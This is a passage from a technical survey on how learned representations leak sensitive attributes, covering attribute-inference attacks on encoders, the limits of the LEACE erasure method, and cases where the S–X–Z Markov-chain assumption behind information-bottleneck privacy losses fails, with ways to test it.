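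Encoders without such a target offer little protection. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, attacked five public encoders, none of which was trained to recognise people. From the representation of a brain scan alone, a random forest identified the patient's sex with up to 91 per cent balanced accuracy on one data set and 96 per cent on another. They also linked scans of the same patient taken weeks or years apart by finding the closest representation. On the most vulnerable encoder, this worked for more than 90 per cent of scans in a set of 150 patients and up to 99 per cent in a set of 69. Chhaglani (2026), in *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, found similar leakage in encoders for household sounds. Given one two-second clip of each of five speakers, an attacker identified the speaker of a new clip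 43 to 72 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The study used only five speakers and 100 clips, so it shows that speaker identity can leak but not how much it usually does.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found that small neural networks can often recover a sensitive attribute after a common defence, LEACE, has been applied. LEACE removes one direction from Z so that two groups have the same average representation. On the data used to fit LEACE, no linear probe can then do better than guessing. They applied it to representations from large pretrained image networks and tested 85 pairs of task and hidden attribute in CelebA. They measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that the attacker's score ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance. On new people, linear attackers scored 0.54 to 0.55, while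 small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90 on the same representations.

LEACE limits only what linear probes can recover, so its failure against neural networks does not show that a funnel encoder would also fail. As with the autoencoders on COMPAS, testing with linear probes alone would have missed most of the leak.

He and colleagues also show that comparing an attacker's score with fundamental leakage can give false reassurance. In their example, which uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, the task is to detect a collapsed lung. The hidden attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88 per cent of images from patients with a tube show a collapsed lung, against 11 per cent of the others, so someone who knows only the diagnosis can predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only Z scored 0.804. Because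 this is below 0.886, the release appears to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

But among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker who also knew the label reached 0.771, well above chance. The two results are compatible because about 80 per cent of the pairs in the overall score have different diagnoses. LEACE made the diagnosis harder to read from Z, which lowered the score on those pairs, but Z still carried information about which patients had tubes within each diagnosis group. An attacker's score above the label-only score therefore proves that Z leaks something beyond the label, but a lower score doesn't settle whether it does.

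The same caution applies to the more favourable results in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026). Eid, Slim and colleagues trained an encoder to send compressed features over a noisy radio channel. The loss combines an information bottleneck with adversarial training. Every five passes through the data, they refit a separate LEACE projection for each task label. On CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, and the hidden attribute was gender. Predicting gender from the smiling label alone gives 58.0 per cent accuracy, about the same as always answering "female".

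| Encoder | Smiling recognised | Gender guessed |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy mechanism | 85.1% | 56.9% |
| Gradient reversal | 84.0% | 70.6% |
| Eid and colleagues' full system | 86.2% | 54.8% |

Eid and colleagues then attacked the full system with a larger network trained for ten times as long, and it did no better. A deeper attacker trained from scratch averaged 57.8 per cent, just below the label-only figure. By these tests, the encoder predicted its task well and hid gender.

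The unprotected encoder also scored below the label-only figure, so either there was little left to hide or the attackers were poor at finding it. Results on a second collection of faces suggest that the attackers may have been weak. There the task was gender and the hidden attribute was race, as in Song and Shmatikov's test. Eid and colleagues' attacker guessed race correctly from the unprotected encoder 17.2 per cent of the time, less than the 18.9 per cent that the label alone allows, while Song and Shmatikov's attacker was 20 points better than a blind guess. But the studies used different photographs, and the radio channel adds noise with about a twentieth of the signal's power, which may have hidden some of the information. The clearest warning in the table is gradient reversal, which made gender much easier to guess than no protection did.

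Eid and colleagues also retrained the system with its privacy terms switched off, including the erasure and the adversary. Attackers guessed gender correctly 55.3 per cent of the time, the same as with all the terms on in that comparison, and accuracy on smiling was slightly higher, at 87.3 against 86.5 per cent. Eid and colleagues attribute the protection to the bottleneck and the erasure acting together, but the erasure was off in this run. The bottleneck was still in place, which fits Atashin and colleagues' finding that compression can protect an attribute without a penalty aimed at it. However, the advantage over the encoder with no privacy mechanism was only 1.6 points, and Eid and colleagues' limit on the surplus information in Z was 256 to 768 nats, hundreds of times more than a binary attribute can contain.

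## When the Markov-chain assumption fails

As long as the chain S–X–Z holds, leakage never exceeds I(S;X), because an attacker who had X could run the encoder and learn anything that Z reveals. If the records carry 0.1 bits about S, even a badly trained encoder cannot leak more than 0.1 bits. The chain also makes leakage equal to I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S), and the decoder-based training loss follows from this expression.

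### The term the chain removes

The leakage identity came from setting I(S;Z|X) to zero. Keeping that term gives the general identity, which holds for any encoder:

I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S) + I(S;Z|X).

*Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) starts from this identity and drops the last term because its encoder's output depends only on X. That term is the information Z gives about S once X is known, and it ranges from 0 to H(S|X).

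Suppose S and X are independent fair bits, and an encoder that receives both outputs Z = S. Z is independent of X, even given S, so I(X;Z) and I(X;Z|S) are both zero. The shortened identity I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S) therefore gives a leakage of zero, but the true leakage is 1 bit, which equals the omitted term I(S;Z|X). An encoder that received only X could not have leaked anything about S, because X is independent of S.

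Whether a training loss accounts for this bit depends on how the designer computes its KL term, which compares the encoder's output distribution with a prior. Suppose the prior is a fair coin. If the KL term uses p(z|x), which averages over S, it is zero because the output is a fair coin for either value of X. The decoder cannot recover X from Z and S, so the reconstruction error is 1 bit, the same as H(X|S), and the ceiling on leakage is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the KL term uses p(z|x,s), each output is certain, so the term is 1 bit and the ceiling is 1 bit, which is correct.

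The second calculation works because I(S;Z) = I(X,S;Z) − I(X;Z|S) holds without the Markov-chain assumption. A network that takes S as an input normally leads to this calculation, since it outputs a mean and a spread for each observed pair (x,s). The loss therefore misses leakage mainly when S affects Z outside the network, for example if a later step rescales each hospital's representations separately.

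*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2018) uses a simpler bound that also holds when the Markov-chain assumption fails. The KL term computed from p(z|x,s) is an upper bound on I(X,S;Z), and therefore on leakage. But I(X,S;Z) is the sum of leakage and I(X;Z|S), the information about the rest of the record that the holder wants to keep. Limiting the KL term to 0.1 bits therefore limits each of them to at most 0.1 bits. For this reason, the paper adds a second bound based on an adversary, which is less restrictive but valid only if the adversary is nearly optimal.

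### Encoders that take S as an input

*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) deliberately gives S to the encoder. Its model treats Z and S as independent causes of the record X. To infer a person's Z from their record, the encoder must account for the effect of S, so it needs both x and s. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) points out that ideal training of such a model would, in principle, make Z independent of S.

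In practice, some dependence between Z and S remains. Louizos and colleagues warn that S can leak into Z when the task label correlates with S, so they add a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy. It compares the averages of many functions of Z between the groups, and with a suitable choice of functions it is zero only when the groups' distributions of Z are identical. Their fast version uses 500 random functions, so it checks only approximately whether the distributions match.

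On COMPAS, where S is whether a defendant is African American, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues estimated a leakage of 0.68 to 1 bit for the fair autoencoder and 0.63 to 1 bit for the privacy-preserving autoencoder, which also receives S. The maximum is 1 bit. If the Markov chain held, leakage near that maximum would require the other columns, such as age and gender, to identify race almost perfectly, which is implausible.

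Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues blame the broken chain but did not test this by retraining the autoencoders without S. The KL term may also have contributed, because it depends on each record's mean and spread and not on whether the two groups' outputs overlap. An encoder that receives S could place the groups in alternating narrow bands of Z without increasing the KL term, and the decoder, which also receives S, could decode either set. A linear probe could not separate the bands, but a random forest could. This is a conjecture, but it fits the gap between the two probes on COMPAS.

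Moyer and colleagues provide a second comparison, between the fair autoencoder and their own method, whose encoder receives only X. On the Adult census data, an adversary guessed sex with 88.2 per cent accuracy from the fair autoencoder's representation and 77.6 per cent from theirs. Always guessing the more common sex would be 67.5 per cent accurate. Both representations gave 84.2 per cent accuracy on the task label. The methods also use different penalties, so the gap in the adversary's accuracy may not come only from giving S to the encoder. On a credit data set of 1,000 people with age as S, both adversaries were less accurate than always guessing the majority class.

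An encoder that needs S cannot process a new person's data until the holder has collected S for that person. Moyer and colleagues note that collecting S may be expensive, impossible or legally inadvisable.

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, train a separate encoder for each group. Each encoder is a normalizing flow, an invertible network whose effect on a probability distribution can be computed exactly. An invertible encoder that received only X would hide nothing, since anyone could reverse it to recover X. With two encoders, a given z corresponds to one possible input from each group. The encoders are trained to make those two inputs about equally probable in their own groups, so that z does not indicate which group it came from.

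Balunović and colleagues do not need the leakage identity, because they can calculate the two groups' distributions of Z directly. If Δ is the statistical distance between them, from 0 to 1, no adversary, however large, can guess a balanced binary S with accuracy above (1 + Δ)/2, which is 55 per cent at Δ = 0.1. The guarantee applies to the estimated distribution of the inputs, though in their experiments it also held for adversaries attacking the real data.

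Their introductory example shows what a group-specific encoder can do. The inputs are points in a plane, with one group above the horizontal axis and the other below, and the label is 1 when a point's two coordinates have the same sign. Multiplying one group's points by −1 moves them exactly onto the other group's, and the sign of the first coordinate then determines the label. But the encoder doesn't need S here, because a point's height reveals its group almost perfectly. An encoder that received only the point could release whether its coordinates have the same sign, with no leakage.

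### Inputs that are missing from the recorded X

*Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (Wang, Basciftci and Ishwar, 2017) uses a separate symbol, W, for whatever the release mechanism observes, so the chain S–W–Z always holds. The chain S–X–Z fails when Z depends on something in W that is missing from the data the holder calls X.

Metadata could make the assumption fail. Suppose the holder defines X as the pixels of a medical scan, but the software also reads the hospital's name from the file header and uses it to adjust the image. If the hospital matches a binary S nine times in ten and the pixels are independent of S, Z could leak 0.531 bits about S even though I(S;X) is zero. This example is inferred from how such software works, not from an experiment.

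The encoder's weights can also carry information about S, because training fits them to particular people. For example, suppose X is an arbitrary ID number and a network memorises the task labels of its training set. If the label agrees with S nine times in ten, the network's output for a training record leaks 0.531 bits about that person's S. Its output for anyone else leaks nothing, because the ID number is unrelated to S.

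In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) found experimental evidence that image encoders trained without labels, using several methods, memorise in this way. Given the trained model and a background-only piece of a training image, such as water or grass, they could infer the foreground object with high accuracy. If X is the background and S the object, Z contains more information about S than X does. Their encoders had no privacy penalty, so we can only infer that funnel encoders memorise S in the same way.

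Linked records break the chain if X means only a person's own record. The MovieLens experiments by Lin and colleagues are direct evidence of this, because the ID numbers alone could not have revealed gender. Redefining X as the whole neighbourhood restores the chain, but it also raises the upper limit on leakage, I(S;X), to include everything the neighbours reveal about S.

Leakage can also add up across separate releases. Suppose two siblings share the same S, and each sibling's label independently matches it 90 per cent of the time. The data holder flips each label with probability 0.2 before releasing it. One release leaks 0.173 bits about S, and the two together leak 0.308. A calculation that treats the siblings as unrelated leaves out the additional leakage.

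Wang and colleagues give a similar example for differential privacy. If either of two close relatives has an infection now, both will have it later. A mechanism that adds independent noise to each person's later status may protect the earlier statuses less well than the later ones, because changing one earlier status can change both later ones. But if the release depends on the earlier statuses only through the later ones, its mutual information with the earlier statuses is no greater than with the later ones.

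If a release affects later data, the recorded X can be a consequence of Z. Suppose Z is a fair bit independent of S, a recipient acts on Z, and the person's next record is X′ = Z xor S. Treating X′ as the input gives I(X′;Z) = 0 and I(X′;Z|S) = 1, so the shortened identity gives a leakage of −1 bit. The omitted term is 1 bit, which restores the total to zero. But a recipient who kept Z and later sees X′ can work out S exactly. A loan decision might have this effect, since later repayment records depend on who received a loan. This route, too, is a deduction, not a measured effect.

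### When giving the encoder S helps

Suppose the input X in the two-bit example is just the label Y, which agrees with S nine times in ten. An encoder that receives only Y must leak whenever its output is useful. One that also receives S can use the following rule:

- If S = 0 and Y = 1, release Z = 1.
- If S = 1 and Y = 1, release Z = 1 with probability 1/9, and Z = 0 otherwise.
- If Y = 0, release Z = 0.

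In either group, one person in ten gets Z = 1, so Z is independent of S. If Z = 1, Y is certain to be 1, and if Z = 0, the probability that Y = 1 falls to 44 per cent. The release carries 0.108 bits about Y with zero leakage. The "Y or a blank" release carries 0.2 bits and also needs S.

For the rule above, the general identity gives a leakage of 0.108 − 0.243 + 0.135 = 0 bits. The last term, I(S;Z|X), is 0.135 bits even though Z reveals nothing about S, because someone who knows Y can learn about S from Z. Without that term, the calculated leakage would be negative. A positive I(S;Z|X) therefore shows that the chain has failed, but not that someone who sees only Z can learn anything about S.

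An encoder that receives S can always release something about Y with zero leakage, unless S determines Y. One way is Calmon and colleagues' coin toss, in which the coin's bias depends on the label within one group, that group's overall rate of heads stays at one half, and everyone else gets a fair coin. *Extended Functional Representation Lemma* (2024) notes that earlier work had established exact conditions for encoders with and without access to S. *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access* (2022) covers cases in which the holder permits some leakage. Its construction takes a representation that is independent of S and adds a randomized response about S.

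Wang and colleagues measured usefulness by how often Z differs from Y, and worked out the least possible leakage for each error rate. Their formulas give these values for the two-bit example:

| Error rate for Y | Leakage if the encoder receives only Y | Leakage if it receives S and Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 10% | 0.320 | 0.278 |
| 20% | 0.173 | 0.119 |
| 30% | 0.075 | 0.029 |
| 40% | 0.019 | 0 |
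| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The better encoder releases Y unchanged when Y differs from S and adds errors only when they agree, so each error makes Z differ from S. An encoder that receives only Y cannot limit its errors to those cases, so some errors change a label that differed from S into one that matches it.

The advantage grows with the number of possible values. With ten values and a 40 per cent chance that S and Y differ, the encoder that receives both can reach zero leakage with an error rate of 50 per cent. At that error rate, an encoder that receives only Y leaks at least 0.27 bits. It reaches zero leakage only at an error rate of 90 per cent, the same as guessing at random.

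Wang and colleagues also proved that giving the encoder S does not help when S and Y are related only through a part that can be worked out exactly from either one. For example, S might be a person's region and income, and Y their region and shoe size, with region, income and shoe size all independent. If the relationship is noisier, as in the two-bit example, an encoder that receives S does strictly better for at least one measure of error.

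An encoder that receives only Y can still be useful when the data holder is unsure how closely S and Y are related. In their symmetric example, the best such encoder adds the same noise however close that relationship is, while the best encoder that receives both S and Y has to set its noise according to how often they agree.

### The second chain in the deep bottleneck

Neural versions of the information bottleneck involve two Markov chains for the task label Y. The first, Y–X–Z, is the counterpart of S–X–Z and holds because the encoder does not receive the label. The second, X–Z–Y, means that X carries no information about the label beyond what Z carries. Wieczorek and Roth (2020), in *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck*, attribute this second chain to the deep model generating Y from Z alone.

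Requiring both chains forces Z to keep all the task information in X, because the first implies that I(Y;Z) is at most I(X;Y) and the second that it is at least I(X;Y). X–Z–Y therefore fails for any representation that gives up some task information for privacy, such as "Y or a blank", which keeps only 0.2 bits out of 1.

Wieczorek and Roth keep X–Z–Y and drop Y–X–Z. They show that the task information then equals

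E[log p(y|z)] + H(Y) + I(Y;Z|X) + L(Y;Z|X),

where the average draws y and z separately for each x. L is the lautum information, which is calculated like mutual information but with the two distributions in the KL divergence swapped. Neither of the last two terms can be negative. The usual training objective includes only the first term, since H(Y) is a constant, so it still gives a lower bound on task information when Y–X–Z fails.

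Leaving out I(S;Z|X) is dangerous because it understates leakage of the sensitive attribute, so the designer may release a representation that leaks more than the calculation shows. The same kind of omission is harmless for the label, since a bound without I(Y;Z|X) only understates how much task information the representation keeps.

The label predictors in funnel losses do not need either chain to hold. If training draws z and y from the same record, any predictor q(y|z) gives a lower bound on I(Y;Z), because q only approximates the true p(y|z). The chain Y–X–Z still matters because it rules out an encoder that copies the label. Such an encoder would score perfectly in training but could not run on new people whose labels are unknown. Wieczorek and Roth note that ruling it out requires only that Z not depend directly on Y.

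### Leaks that leave the chain intact

A representation with zero leakage can still reveal S to a recipient who already knows something about the person. In the two-bit example, Z = N and I(S;Z) = 0, but a recipient who knows the label Y can use N to remove the remaining 0.469 bits of uncertainty about S, so I(S;Z|Y) = 0.469 bits. This happens even though the encoder received only X = (S, Y) and the Markov chain holds.

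This attacker gains only 0.269 bits from "Y or a blank", which the two-term funnel scores the same as N. The encoder releases a blank only when S and Y agree, so a blank reveals S with certainty for 80 per cent of people. For the other 20 per cent, the attacker has only a 50:50 guess. Overall accuracy stays at 90 per cent, while N raises it to 100 per cent. Stadler and colleagues account for this kind of leak by assuming from the start that the attacker knows the label.

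The chain does limit what side information can add. Let V be anything the attacker knows, and suppose Z depends on S and V only through X. Then

I(S;Z|V) ≤ I(X;Z|V) = I(X;Z) − I(V;Z) ≤ I(X;Z).

For N, I(X;Z) is 0.469 bits, which equals the gain of the attacker who knows Y, so the limit cannot be lower in general. Compression therefore gives some protection against attackers whose knowledge the designer cannot foresee, while a penalty on I(S;Z) alone does not.

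A change in the population can also create leakage. Suppose the holder designs "Y or a blank" when Y agrees with S 90 per cent of the time, and agreement later falls to 80 per cent. The encoder is unchanged and still receives only X, but its output now leaks 0.032 bits because the probabilities no longer balance between the groups. N still leaks nothing as long as S and Y disagree equally often in both groups. The guarantee from Balunović and colleagues has the same limitation because it depends on densities estimated from past data.

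The holder may also have protected the wrong attribute. In an example from Atashin and colleagues, the designer tries to hide gender while the adversary wants to identify the person or read their facial expression. A low I(S;Z) guarantees low leakage of another attribute only if that attribute depends on Z only through S. For instance, hiding exact age also hides age band, but hiding gender does not hide identity.

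### Testing the chain

The most direct test of the Markov-chain assumption is to run the encoder twice on the same x with the same random numbers, changing only S, the metadata, or a neighbour's record. If Z changes, it depends on something outside X. The test needs no statistical estimate, but it requires access to all the release software, including any steps after the network. It cannot detect information about S stored in the weights, because changing S after training does not change the weights.

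A holder who has only records of S, X and Z can estimate

I(S;Z|X) = H(S|X) − H(S|X,Z).

One classifier predicts S from X, and another predicts S from X and Z. The drop in cross-entropy on new records from the first to the second estimates I(S; Z | X), which is zero when the Markov chain S → X → Z holds. If S and X are independent fair bits and Z = S, the cross-entropy falls from 1 bit to zero, so the estimate is 1 bit.

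The estimate can be wrong in either direction, because each classifier's cross-entropy is only an upper bound on the uncertainty. A weak classifier may also predict S better with Z because the encoder has already extracted useful features from X, which would make an intact chain look broken. A fairer comparison gives the first classifier a decoy representation, which the encoder generates from the same x and a value of S drawn at random from the estimated p(s|x). Both classifiers then have similar features, but only the second has a Z that could depend on the person's actual S.

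Probes can also show that the chain has failed, since no attack on Z can outperform the best possible attack on X while the chain holds. In practice nobody knows the best possible attack on X, so the probes on Z and X need similar capacity and training data. Razeghi and colleagues' race probes apparently did not meet this condition.

Probes can also miss leaks. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) reports that predicting S from Z may make unfair representations look fair. It also matters whose records are probed. Machado de Freitas and Geiger ran their probes on test records, so they measured what the encoder reveals about new people, but not what its weights may have memorised about the people it trained on.

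To test for memorisation, the holder trains a probe to predict S from some people's representations, then compares its accuracy on people from the encoder's training set with its accuracy on people the encoder has never processed. Neither group includes the probe's own training examples. If accuracy is clearly higher on the encoder's training set, the weights have probably memorised something about S. The holder then needs to repeat the test on newly collected records, because a probe score from the original population is a poor guide to leakage after the relationship between S and X has changed.
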